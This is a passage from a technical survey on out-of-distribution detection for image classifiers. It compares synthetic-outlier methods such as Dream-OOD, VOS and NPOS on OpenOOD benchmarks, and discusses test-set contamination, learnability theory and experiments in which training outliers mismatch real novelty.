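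A more basic check is to count how many supposed outliers still show a known class. The papers on Dream-OOD, NCIS, BOOD and GOOD rely on sample pictures for this and don't report a proportion. A side experiment by Du, Sun and colleagues offers a hint. They generated images around typical training photographs and added them to the ImageNet-100 training set under the original class label. Accuracy rose from 87.3% without the extra images to 88.5% with images generated at a variance of 0.01, but stayed at 87.3% with a variance of 0.03, the value they recommend for outliers.

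If most of the 100,000 generated pictures had not shown their labeled class, adding them to about 130,000 photographs would probably have lowered accuracy. Many pictures made with that much noise may therefore still show their class. However, the network may also have learned to treat generated pictures separately, which would have limited the damage from wrong labels. Fewer of Dream-OOD's actual outliers should show their class, because Dream-OOD starts from less typical photographs and keeps the farthest of several noisy vectors.

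### What the methods need and cost

All of these methods need a diffusion model that can generate images close to the ID data. Their other requirements and reported resource use differ.

| Method | Needs besides Stable Diffusion | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-OOD | Class names and an image encoder trained to match them | 8.2 hours for the encoder, 10.1 for 100,000 images, 8.5 for the detector |
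| NCIS | Class names, a prompt vector for each training image, and an invertible network | 13 hours on eight A100 processors for the vectors, plus 30 to 40 minutes for the network |
| BOOD | Same as Dream-OOD | 16.7 hours in total, including 7.5 for the images |
| GOOD | Class names and a trained ID classifier | 5.7 times the usual time per image, for 23,000 images |

These figures come from different hardware and sometimes different datasets. Liao and colleagues put Dream-OOD at 16.7 hours as well, while the figures in its own paper add up to 26.8. Du, Sun and colleagues needed about 8.2 hours to train either an ordinary classifier or VOS on ImageNet-100, so by their figures, generating outlier images roughly triples the training time.

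Computing NCIS's prompt vectors for CIFAR-100 took about 104 processor-hours, but Doorenbos and colleagues found that embedding only a fraction of the training images reduced performance only slightly. Generating GOOD's 23,000 guided images takes about as long as generating 131,000 unguided ones. GOOD saves time by skipping the encoder, but needs extra memory and computation to run the classifier within each generation step.

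SONA needs labels for things outside the known classes, which Yoon and colleagues take from the 800 ImageNet classes that are not in ImageNet-200.

### What the generator has already seen

Suppose Dream-OOD generates outliers for the hound classifier. Stable Diffusion was almost certainly trained on many captioned photographs of beagles. When Dream-OOD moves a prompt vector slightly away from "bloodhound", one of the nearest things Stable Diffusion can generate is a beagle. The detector may then train on beagles before a test in which beagles are supposed to be new.

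Du, Sun and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as using only the ID data and the class names. The user provides nothing else, but the method also relies on what Stable Diffusion learned from five billion web images. The plants, scenes and textures in the standard test sets are common subjects of web photographs. A detector can do well on them because the generator has produced similar images, even if nobody chose those subjects as outliers.

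Some methods also take in this knowledge through words. SONA's 800 labels don't include its near-OOD test classes, but those classes come from sets chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's classes, so the labels cover much of the same subject matter. SynOOD relies on a language model's suggestions and on CLIP's training on web data, and *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) gets its list of unusual objects from ChatGPT.

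A small experiment by Gao and colleagues illustrates the problem, though they designed it to show that their guidance is meaningful. They took a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 and trained a classifier on only five of its ten classes. When they guided the generator away from those five classes, its samples moved towards the other five, according to the caption, or into unfamiliar regions in between, according to the text. But the generator had already been trained on all ten classes. The obvious control is to train it on only the classifier's five classes and repeat the test.

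None of the experiments with Dream-OOD, NCIS, BOOD and GOOD removes the test classes from the generator's training data to measure how much of the gain remains. Retraining Stable Diffusion without those classes would be very expensive, but a CIFAR-sized model would be enough for a first answer. Another option is to test on images that the generator can't have seen, such as photos of products designed after its training data were collected.

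The closest thing to a control is Dream-OOD's comparison with prompts that name other classes. For ImageNet-100, Du, Sun and colleagues generated images of the other 900 ImageNet classes. Training with these images gave an AUROC of 87.8%, below the 89.5% of the energy score without outliers, so a generator's ability to draw hundreds of other things isn't enough by itself. However, the 900 classes did not include the test classes, and the same generator made the images for both methods. The comparison therefore doesn't test how Dream-OOD would do with a generator that had not been trained on anything like the test images.

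Several researchers expect their methods to work less well on data unlike the generator's training data. Doorenbos and colleagues name medical imaging as a domain where Stable Diffusion limits the realism of the outliers, and Liao and colleagues warn about any dataset far from the training data. In Karzanov and Detyniecki's retinopathy test, NCIS still helped, but less than GCOS, which uses no generator.

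Gao and colleagues blame the same limit for poor results on textures, which they say Stable Diffusion imitates poorly. With ImageNet-100 as the ID data, Dream-OOD, NCIS and BOOD accepted between 45% and 54% of the texture images. But the choice of score must also affect the results, since nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary network trained without outliers accepted only 12.9%.

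## What shared near-OOD benchmarks show

Most of the results so far come from the papers that introduced each method, and each paper used its own network, test sets and rival methods. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the evaluations in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent choice of ID and OOD datasets. Some researchers had trained or tuned their detectors on the same OOD data they used for testing. For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran about 40 methods on the same data, mostly with the same network and training schedule.

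### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

The protocol has four benchmarks, one for each ID dataset. ImageNet-1K has a thousand classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it.

| ID data | Near-OOD tests | Far-OOD tests | Training outliers | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 597 ImageNet classes | 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet |
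| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | As above | As above | As above |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | The other 800 ImageNet classes | Part of OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | As above | None | Part of OpenImage-O |

In the CIFAR benchmarks, the near sets show objects, while the far sets show handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), patterns and scenes. Tiny ImageNet contains shrunken photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. SSB-hard has 49,000 photographs from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) introduced NINCO, which has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes.

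Training, validation and test outliers have no classes in common. Zhang and colleagues also removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. They used the validation outliers and some held-back ID images to tune the scoring methods and to choose which saved version of each network to test.

For the three smaller benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, for 100 epochs, though some methods used their own training settings. They repeated each experiment three times. They reported no ImageNet-1K results for VOS, NPOS or CSI because they lacked the computation these methods needed. Li and Zhang later timed VOS at 3.4 seconds per batch of outliers on ImageNet-1K, compared with 0.02 seconds on CIFAR-10. With 256 photographs per training step, making outliers on ImageNet-1K would take more than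 four hours for each pass through the 1.2 million training images.

### Few near-OOD gains over ordinary networks

The next table gives near-OOD AUROC, far-OOD AUROC and classification accuracy, in that order, as percentages. The softmax and nearest-neighbour scores use the same ordinary network, trained without outliers. The last three rows are newer, self-reported results. One is from *OODD* (2025), which combines a dictionary that changes during testing with outliers made by cropping images.

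| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax score | 88.0 / 90.7 / 95.1 | 80.3 / 77.8 / 77.3 | 83.3 / 90.1 / 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 / 93.0 / 95.1 | 80.2 / 82.4 / 77.3 | 81.6 / 93.2 / 86.4 |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 / 94.3 | 80.9 / 81.3 / 77.2 | 82.5 / 91.0 / 86.2 |
| NPOS | 89.8 / 94.1 / – | 78.4 / 82.3 / – | 79.4 / 94.5 / – |
| CSI | 89.5 / 92.0 / 91.2 | 71.5 / 66.3 / 61.6 | – |
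| MixOE | 88.7 / 91.9 / 94.6 | 81.0 / 76.4 / 75.1 | 82.6 / 88.3 / 85.7 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 / 94.6 | 88.3 / 81.4 / 76.8 | 84.8 / 89.0 / 85.8 |
| BootOOD (authors' figures) | 92.4 / – / 95.1 | 83.1 / – / 78.9 | 84.2 / – / 86.6 |
| OODD (authors' figures) | – | – / 93.6 / – | – |
| SONA (authors' figures) | – | – | 88.4 / – / – |

Zhang and colleagues report eleven near-OOD results for VOS, NPOS, CSI and MixOE, and only two beat the better of the two ordinary scores. VOS and MixOE each did so on CIFAR-100, by about 0.7 points. That is more than the standard deviation across runs, which was 0.1 points for the softmax score, 0.3 for VOS and 0.2 for MixOE. However, the energy score on the ordinary network reached 80.9%, the same as VOS, so VOS's small advantage depends on comparing it with a different kind of score.

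Outlier exposure, which uses real photographs, gained far more. It beat the better ordinary score by 4.2 points on CIFAR-10, 8.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet-200, with a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points.

CSI's results on CIFAR-100 are poor, but its classifier was also poor, at 61.6% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 91.2% in the shared benchmark, compared with the 94.8% Tack and colleagues reported, so the benchmark may not show the method at its best. Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler use of rotation, an ordinary classifier with an extra output that predicts how far an image has been turned. It did better than CSI, with 92.7% near-OOD and 96.6% far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10.

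### Comparing each method with its closest relative

A fairer test of the outliers compares each method with a similar one that doesn't use them. VOS scores images by energy, so a natural comparison is the energy score on an ordinary network. NPOS is closest to CIDER, since both train the feature layers without a final classification layer. MixOE and outlier exposure both use the softmax score. The table gives the change in near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, in percentage points.

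| Comparison | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS against energy score | +0.1 / −0.4 | 0.0 / +1.6 | 0.0 / +0.1 |
| NPOS against CIDER | −0.9 / −0.6 | +5.3 / +1.8 | −1.2 / +3.8 |
| MixOE against softmax score | +0.7 / +1.2 | +0.7 / −1.4 | −0.7 / −1.9 |
| Outlier exposure against softmax score | +6.8 / +5.3 | +8.0 / +3.7 | +1.5 / −1.1 |

VOS makes no measurable difference to near-OOD detection on any of the three datasets. This would be expected if its outliers are hardly farther from the class means than real features, as the calculation for Gaussian features suggested. VOS shows a clear gain only on the far-OOD CIFAR-100 tests.

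On CIFAR-100, NPOS beat CIDER by 5.3 points in near-OOD detection, but both did worse than the softmax score on an ordinary network. On ImageNet-200, the differences between NPOS and CIDER are hard to interpret because CIDER's results varied by about 1.7 points between runs.

MixOE's near-OOD gain on CIFAR-10 is smaller than its standard deviation of 0.8 points. On ImageNet-200, the benchmark also includes RegMixup, which trains on blends of known images as ordinary augmentation, not as outliers. With the softmax score, RegMixup reached 84.1% on near-OOD tests and 90.8% on far-OOD tests, better than MixOE on both. It also raised accuracy to 87.3%. This fits the earlier finding that about half of MixOE's benefit on collections of birds, cars and similar subjects came from augmentation alone.

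Near-OOD and far-OOD gains often don't coincide. NPOS beats nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary network by more than a point on the far tests for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200, but it does worse on the near tests for all three datasets. Compared with the softmax score, predicting rotation on CIFAR-100 raised far-OOD AUROC by 10.6 points but lowered near-OOD AUROC by 3.8. Across the scoring methods on ImageNet-1K, near-OOD and far-OOD results tend to improve together, but near-OOD detection has improved more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mostly designed and tested their methods with far-OOD data.

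The results for outlier exposure show how much the choice of outliers matters. On CIFAR-100, it averages 88.3% across the two near-OOD test sets, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues attribute this high score to the similarity between Tiny ImageNet and the 597 classes of outliers used in training. Both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, while the CIFAR images come from another collection. The average could therefore hide a large difference between the test sets, since scores of 99% on Tiny ImageNet and 77.6% on CIFAR-10 would also average 88.3%.

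### Newer results

BootOOD scores 1.8 points higher than nearest-neighbour distance on CIFAR-10, but slightly lower than the benchmark's result for rotation prediction. Wang and colleagues say it beats every method trained with real outliers on CIFAR-100, but the benchmark lists outlier exposure at 88.3%, compared with 83.1% for BootOOD. They also give NPOS the same figures on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 (an AUROC of 74.4%), which looks like a copying error, as the benchmark lists 78.4% and 79.4% respectively.

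On CIFAR-100, OODD's far-OOD AUROC is 11 points higher than the nearest-neighbour score's. The paper describes its near-OOD detection only as comparable to other methods, though it has the highest near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100. OODD's dictionary also changes during testing, so the cropped outliers may not account for all of the far-OOD gain.

SONA has the largest near-OOD gain of the three, 5.1 points over the softmax score on ImageNet-200. But it edits photographs with Stable Diffusion, whose training images probably included many of the object types in SSB-hard and NINCO. The other methods in the table started without information about those object types.

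### The effect of a pretrained encoder

Pretraining can improve near-OOD detection more than any of these methods, even without outliers. In 2021, Fort and colleagues gained about 11 points this way on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10.

The architecture doesn't seem to explain such gains. Zhang and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with two transformers trained only on ImageNet-1K. The transformers classified about 81% of the images correctly, compared with 76% for the ResNet, but were not noticeably better at OOD detection. But a linear classifier on features from DINOv2, an encoder trained on a large collection of unlabelled images, beat a fully supervised transformer of the same size in classification and in every OOD test. CLIP clearly improved far-OOD detection, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

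Current encoders make even fewer errors on NINCO. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) combined eight supervised encoders with 21 scores that need no outlier training. The encoders included DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, and EVA02, which is trained first on unlabelled images and then on ImageNet-21K and ImageNet-1K. The paper's published ratio implies that the best combination accepted about 17% of the NINCO images at the usual threshold.

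A paper that combines a stronger encoder with synthetic outliers needs a control that uses the same encoder without synthetic outliers. Fine-tuning an encoder on synthetic images may also bring out knowledge it already had from pretraining.

Pretraining also changes what the test measures. SSB-hard takes its classes from ImageNet-21K, and five of the eight encoders that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested had trained on ImageNet-21K labels. These encoders may therefore have already learned the classes that count as unknown in the test. If one of them rejects a beagle, it may do so because it learned to recognise beagles in pretraining. That is useful in practice, but it doesn't show how the encoder would handle a class absent from its training data.

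### Longer training and tuning on outliers

Extra training time may also cause some of the improvement. Wang and colleagues start BootOOD from the benchmark's trained networks and train them further, first without outliers and then with them. They compare it with scores from ordinary networks that didn't get this extra training. In their tests on CIFAR-100, skipping the outlier-free phase lowered AUROC by 2.6% and raised FPR95 by 9.7%. The outlier losses also matter, but the comparison with ordinary networks doesn't separate the two effects. A network trained for equally long without outliers would be a better baseline.

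Tuning gives some methods another advantage. The softmax score has nothing to tune, but the other scores may have several settings, and a training method has many saved versions of the network to choose from. Earlier researchers sometimes chose settings by looking at the OOD test images. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by using separate validation outliers, but someone with no examples of novelty can't tune a detector that way either. The published figures therefore show how well a method performs when suitable outliers are available for tuning.

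The choice of validation outliers can also favour one kind of test. On the CIFAR benchmarks, these outliers come from Tiny ImageNet, which also supplies half of the near-OOD average. A setting that works well on shrunken ImageNet photographs will probably do well on that half, even though the classes are different. On the ImageNet benchmarks, the validation outliers come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD set, so tuning may favour settings that do well on distant inputs even if they do worse on near ones. Repeating the experiments with settings chosen only from ID data would show how much the rankings depend on the validation outliers.

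### Known objects in the OOD test sets

The test sets contain errors. Bitterwolf and colleagues define an OOD image for ImageNet-1K as one that shows none of the dataset's thousand classes, even in the background. They examined 400 random images from each of the popular test sets and left out the unclear ones. The table gives the share of the remaining images that showed an ImageNet-1K class.

| Test set | Images showing a known class |
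|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some errors come from the labels. SSB-hard counts the rainbow lorikeet as a new class, although ImageNet already has a lorikeet class. Other images contain a known object. For example, a photograph in the "striped" texture class shows a zebra.

These errors lower the scores of good detectors. In one example, a strong transformer recognised the oranges behind a flying fox, and the test counted its confident answer as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and was scored as correctly rejecting the image. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed images containing known objects from their Places sample, FPR95 fell by 19.6 points for the softmax score and by 26.3 for the Mahalanobis score, so the errors had understated the difference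 between the two.

A rough calculation shows how much this affects the near-OOD average on ImageNet-1K. Suppose a detector always scores new objects above known ones, and gives the 41.6% of SSB-hard images with known objects the same range of scores as ordinary ID photographs. Its AUROC on those images is 50%, so its AUROC on the whole set is

0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79.2%

Even with a perfect result on NINCO, the detector's near-OOD average would be only 89.6%. The highest near-OOD figure that Zhang and colleagues report on ImageNet-1K is 82.2%, for a scoring method combined with AugMix data augmentation. Much of the gap between 82.2% and 100% may therefore come from contaminated test images. The problem is probably smaller for ImageNet-200, where an image counts as contaminated only if it shows one of 200 classes.

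To build NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues checked every image by hand and removed any that showed a known class or that they were unsure about. They tested eleven scoring methods on it, and many didn't consistently beat the softmax score. They also made simple artificial images, some like those a faulty camera might produce. Many detectors failed on these too, especially detectors that did well on natural photographs. ImageNet-OOD, another hand-checked set, has 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

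### Novelty from a handful of collections

The four benchmarks draw all their OOD images from eleven collections, only five of which serve as near-OOD data. Many papers on synthetic outliers use the same few collections, and researchers usually publish the version of a method that works best on them. This can favour methods that suit those images, even if nobody trains on them.

The choice among these collections can also change the ranking of methods. *ARES* (2025) ran several methods mostly with OpenOOD code, but on an older group of far-OOD test sets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, VOS had a higher AUROC than NPOS on scenes from LSUN-C (93.7% vs. 77.3%), but a lower one on house numbers (81.6% vs. 97.0%). Over all five test sets, VOS beat MixOE by 4.4 points in AUROC, but its FPR95 was 8.4 points worse.

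No test set can be a random sample of everything a detector might encounter, so Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes for difficulty and variety. The near-OOD sets consist of new object classes, mostly in ordinary photographs. They resemble the beagle problem, but they provide little evidence about whether a detector would catch a new disease in a scan or a scratch on a screw. Tests that hold out a whole kind of novelty are better for measuring that.

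The standard protocol also doesn't test detectors on images of known classes that differ from the training data, such as a blurred photograph of a bloodhound. Zhang and colleagues ran a separate test that counted corrupted, restyled and newly collected images of known classes as ID data. The softmax score's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. A method trained to reject altered copies of its training images could do even worse, but the ImageNet-1K results don't include VOS, NPOS, CSI or MixOE.

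NINCO may still be easier than real novel images close to the training data. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that its images come from outside ImageNet's own collection process, so a detector might use differences in style. They built a test set from 655 mislabelled images in ImageNet-1K's validation data that show something outside the thousand classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled as an electric ray. At least two people checked each image, with help from a language model and reverse image searches.

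The best combination of supervised encoder and score accepted 64.4% of these images, about 3.8 times the best rate on NINCO. The best score for a ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. With only 655 images, each figure is uncertain by about three or four percentage points, much less than the gap to NINCO.

This gap doesn't show how much detectors rely on style, because the new images are also harder. The people who checked ImageNet's labels had already accepted a wrong label for each one. The training photographs were checked in a similar way and probably contain similar mistakes, so a classifier may have learned to label fish like these as electric rays. The test also covers only scores that need no outlier training, so it doesn't show whether synthetic outliers would help with these images.

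## What happens when real novelty differs from the training outliers

Learning theory limits what any training method can guarantee when real novelty differs from the training outliers. Several experiments have deliberately created this mismatch.

### What learning theory rules out

Fang (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning theory to study when detection is learnable. Roughly, a detection problem is learnable if some training procedure, given enough in-distribution data, almost always gets close to the lowest possible error for every kind of novelty in a given family. Fang finds a condition that every learnable problem must meet and uses it to prove that detection is not learnable in several scenarios. Some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice, and Fang also gives necessary and sufficient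 conditions for learnability in several more practical scenarios.

A procedure that uses only ID data produces the same detector whatever novelty comes later, so if different kinds of novelty call for different detectors, it must fail on some of them. Suppose ID inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and half of all test inputs are novel. If the novel inputs lie between 2 and 3, the best detector accepts everything from 0 to 1 and makes no errors. If they lie between 0.9 and 1, the best detector rejects that strip, which wrongly rejects a tenth of the ID inputs and gives an overall error of 5%. A detector can compromise by rejecting part of the strip, but however much ID data the procedure uses, the error in one of the two cases will be at least 4.5 percentage points above the best possible.

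A detector can fail even when ID and novel inputs don't overlap. If ID inputs lie between 0 and 1 on a line, a detector with a single cut-off can separate them from novel inputs around 3 or around −3, but not from both. A more flexible detector could accept only the interval from 0 to 1, but it would need information beyond the ID data to set those limits.

Synthetic outliers can supply information about possible novelty, but they are generated before the real novelty appears. A fixed synthesis method computes them from the in-distribution (ID) data and random numbers, so training produces the same detector whatever novelty comes later. A pretrained generator adds outside knowledge, but that knowledge is also fixed in advance.

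In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) consider the existing theory too pessimistic, given that detection works reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case in the family, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount may depend on the case. Several negative results become positive under the non-uniform definition, and the paper gives algorithms for the learnable cases.

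One simple detector rejects any input farther than a distance r from all its training examples, where r shrinks slowly as the training set grows. With enough training data, it will reject novel inputs if there is a gap between them and the ID data. Smaller gaps require more data, so no single amount is enough for every gap. If the gap is half as wide, the detector needs about 2ᵈ times as many examples in d dimensions. A guarantee of this kind is therefore weakest for near-OOD inputs such as the beagle.

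### Training on one kind of anomaly and testing on others

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, trained detectors on normal data and one real class of anomaly, then tested them separately on other classes. To compare two detectors they use the relative scoring bias:

ξ(s, s′) = TPR(s′) − TPR(s)

Here s and s′ are the detectors' novelty scores. TPR is the true positive rate, or recall, which is the share of anomalies a detector catches when its threshold allows a fixed rate of false alarms (5% in these experiments). If s comes from a detector trained only on normal data and s′ from one also trained on anomalies, a positive ξ means that training on anomalies helped. ξ depends on the test anomalies, so the same two detectors can have a positive ξ for one class of anomalies and a negative ξ for another.

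Ye and colleagues also prove how many validation examples are enough to estimate ξ, but their bound is loose. If one example in ten is an anomaly, it requires more than five million examples to guarantee an error below five percentage points with 95% confidence. It also assumes that the anomalies are an unbiased sample of those the detector will face, and nobody has such a sample of unforeseen novelty.

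The experiments covered six models. Two learn only from normal data:

- Deep SVDD pulls the feature vectors of normal examples towards a centre and scores a test input by its distance from that centre. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier extend it by pushing known anomalies away.
- An autoencoder compresses each input, reconstructs it and uses the reconstruction error as its score. Two extensions, the supervised autoencoder and the autoencoding binary classifier, also learn to reconstruct known anomalies badly.

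Ye and colleagues used three datasets: small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), satellite images of soil and crops (StatLog), and measurements of mobile-phone radio signals during normal use and four kinds of attack. The training data for the clothing tests consisted of 6,000 tops, which were the normal class, and 600 anomalies. The table gives recall for Deep SVDD, which was trained only on tops, and for Deep SAD with three choices of training anomalies.

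| Test class | Tops only | With shirts | With sneakers | With half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

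Training on shirts, which resemble tops, made the detector far better at catching pullovers and coats. But it missed most of the boots, which the baseline had nearly always caught. Average recall over the eight classes other than shirts rose only from 38% to 40%, so the average alone would not have shown either effect.

The result was more extreme on the radio data. When the training anomalies were one kind of narrowband attack, which resembles normal use, Deep SAD's recall on another narrowband attack rose from 2% to 93%, but its recall on two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. The other three models trained on anomalies caught between 43% and 54% of the wideband attacks.

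Anomalies far from the normal data did much less harm. Training on sneakers raised recall on bags, boots and sandals and left Deep SAD's other results almost unchanged. One exception was the hypersphere classifier, whose recall on trousers fell from 32% to 11%. Training on a wideband attack did no harm but helped very little, because the baseline already caught 99% of wideband attacks and Deep SAD still caught at most 6% of narrowband ones.

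The hypersphere models show the same pattern on the satellite images. With very damp grey soil as the normal class, training on damp grey soil raised Deep SAD's recall on ordinary grey soil from 45% to 92%, but lowered it on soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%. Training on red soil, which is less similar to the normal class, raised recall on every test class. The autoencoder initially detected almost no examples from three of the five test classes, so its results are not very informative.

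### Why close outliers can do more damage

A detector trained on tops and shirts learns how typical an input is of tops relative to shirts. A boot is typical of neither, so the training data do little to determine its score. Ye and colleagues suggest that training anomalies close to the normal data change the score more and therefore affect unseen classes unevenly. Sneakers are easy to tell from tops, so a network can probably learn to reject them without changing much else.

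Training on both shirts and sneakers restored most of what shirts alone had lost. Recall on boots rose back to 95%, but recall on trousers stayed at 5%. All four models trained on the mixture lost recall on trousers. Ye and colleagues attribute this to trousers being relatively unlike both training classes. Their pixel-based distance measure doesn't quite support this explanation, since trousers are 0.06 from shirts, while boots are 0.07 from sneakers, the nearer training class. Dresses and bags are equally far from shirts, yet training on shirts raised recall on dresses and lowered it on bags. Pixel distance is therefore a poor predictor of which kinds of novelty a detector will start to miss.

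These results may overstate the risk of training on synthetic outliers. The training anomalies in the main tests came from a single real class, so they differed from the normal data in similar ways. VOS places outliers around every known class, and CSI rotates every training image, so their outliers should cover more of the directions in which new data can differ. The datasets and networks were also small, and each detector had one normal class and no breeds to tell apart. VOS lowered AUROC on damaged industrial products by 14 points, but nobody has shown that a mismatch between the synthetic outliers and the real damage was the cause.

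### Blue digits

Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024), in *Reimagining Anomalies*, created a similar mismatch in colour alone. They took handwritten digits in seven colours and counted a digit as normal if it was red or a 1, so a blue 7 and a green 7 were both anomalies. They trained a binary classifier on the normal digits and only the blue anomalies, then tested it on anomalies of every colour.

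The classifier's AUROC was 75%, compared with 98% for a detector trained with the same loss but with coloured handwritten letters as outliers. Liznerski and colleagues don't give figures for each colour in their main results. If the six anomalous colours were equally common in the test and the classifier was perfect on blue, its average on the other five would have been about 70%, still well above the 50% expected from guessing.

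To find out what the classifiers had learned, Liznerski and colleagues trained a generator to edit each anomaly until the classifier rated it normal. For the classifier trained with letters, the edits correctly turned digits red or changed them into a 1, either of which makes a digit normal. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, the edits roughly worked on a blue 0, but a cyan 5 and a yellow 8 did not end up looking normal. The researchers conclude that this classifier had learned to treat blue itself as a sign of an anomaly.

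The edited images are weaker evidence than the AUROC. The method can train its generator on the same data as the detector, so the generator may also have worked poorly on colours missing from that data. The comparison detector also had an advantage, because the letters used to train it came in the same colours as the test digits. Its training included no anomalous digits, yet it did much better than a classifier trained on real anomalies of one colour, so variety seems to have mattered more here than using real anomalies.

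### When a transformation matches the anomaly

In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023) tested what happens when real novelties differ from the synthetic examples used in training. They call the work a meta-analysis, but they ran new experiments instead of pooling published results. They compared 13 transformations, including rotation, CutPaste, blur, noise and colour inversion, on 420 detection tasks.

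In 360 of the tasks, one class from a dataset of digits, clothing, house numbers or CIFAR-10 photographs was normal and another was novel. The other 60 used artificial anomalies. Yoo and colleagues made these by erasing a patch of a normal image (CutOut), turning the image upside down or inverting its colours, so they could train a detector on the same transformation that produced the test anomalies or on a different one.

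They used three detectors. The first was Deep SAD, with transformed images in place of real anomalies. The second was a denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover the original image from a transformed copy, so an anomaly resembling the transformed copies should have a large reconstruction error. The third predicted which transformation an image had undergone, much like CSI's rotation head. Deep SVDD was the baseline for the first detector, and an ordinary autoencoder was the baseline for the second.

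The table gives Deep SAD's AUROC on CIFAR-10. The last transformation, GEOM, combines rotating, flipping and shifting.

| Training transformation | Erased patch | Upside down | Inverted colours | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase a patch | 99.9% | 58.0% | 55.6% | 59.2% |
| Turn upside down | 72.7% | 87.6% | 73.1% | 69.1% |
| Invert colours | 67.4% | 65.9% | 97.3% | 69.5% |
| GEOM | 93.8% | 75.8% | 69.9% | 68.2% |

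Training on the matching transformation gives the best result for each kind of artificial anomaly, and the other two detectors show the same pattern. A detector trained on erased patches finds them almost perfectly, but is barely better than guessing at finding inverted colours. None of the four transformations works well for detecting new classes.

A poor match can also make a detector worse than its baseline. When the test anomalies had erased patches, the three transformations that alter a small part of the image improved the denoising autoencoder, but nine of the other ten significantly lowered its AUROC. The amount of change matters too. Erasing patches up to 40% of the image's width improved detection, but patches of 60% or more worsened it, because the patches in the test images averaged 19%.

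However, a mismatch doesn't always hurt detection. None of the 13 transformations significantly harmed the denoising autoencoder when the test images were upside down or had inverted colours. It is also hard to judge from the type of transformation how well the training outliers match the real novelty. GEOM changes the entire image, yet Deep SAD trained with it detected erased patches with an AUROC of 93.8%.

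### Does the same rule hold for new classes?

Yoo and colleagues conclude that training on transformed images helps when the transformation resembles the process that produces the real anomalies. They know that process in the artificial tests but not for new classes, where the rule is difficult to test because they can only infer a good match from a good result.

When a detector for house numbers trains on rotated 6s as outliers, it in effect trains on 9s, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. With 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the novel one, rotation raised the autoencoder's AUROC from 54.9% to 90.3%.

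Across all 360 tasks with new classes, rotation and flipping helped most, for both the denoising autoencoder and Deep SAD. Yoo and colleagues suggest that this is because many of these objects have a usual orientation. But five of the 13 transformations, including blur and colour inversion, significantly lowered Deep SAD's results over the four datasets. Colour inversion was still the best of the four transformations in the table on CIFAR-10's new classes, so a transformation that works well on one dataset can work badly on others.

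Yoo and colleagues also found the uneven effect that Ye and colleagues had reported. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training Deep SAD on rotated aeroplanes improved its average AUROC. It became better at detecting birds, frogs and deer, but worse at detecting cars and trucks, which had been easier for the baseline to detect. They point out that many images of rotated aeroplanes contain sky, as many pictures of birds do, whereas cars and trucks stand on the ground. This example covers only one normal class and one transformation, but it shows that the bias can arise without varied real images. CSI also had trouble detecting cars when aeroplanes were the normal class.

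Yoo and colleagues argue that published practice hides such failures. Some papers vary the transformations or outlier collections between test sets to suit the anomalies in each. For example, one study used a mixing method for most of its datasets but images from another medical dataset for three medical ones. A user who doesn't know what anomalies to expect can't make that choice.

### Choosing outliers with unlabelled data

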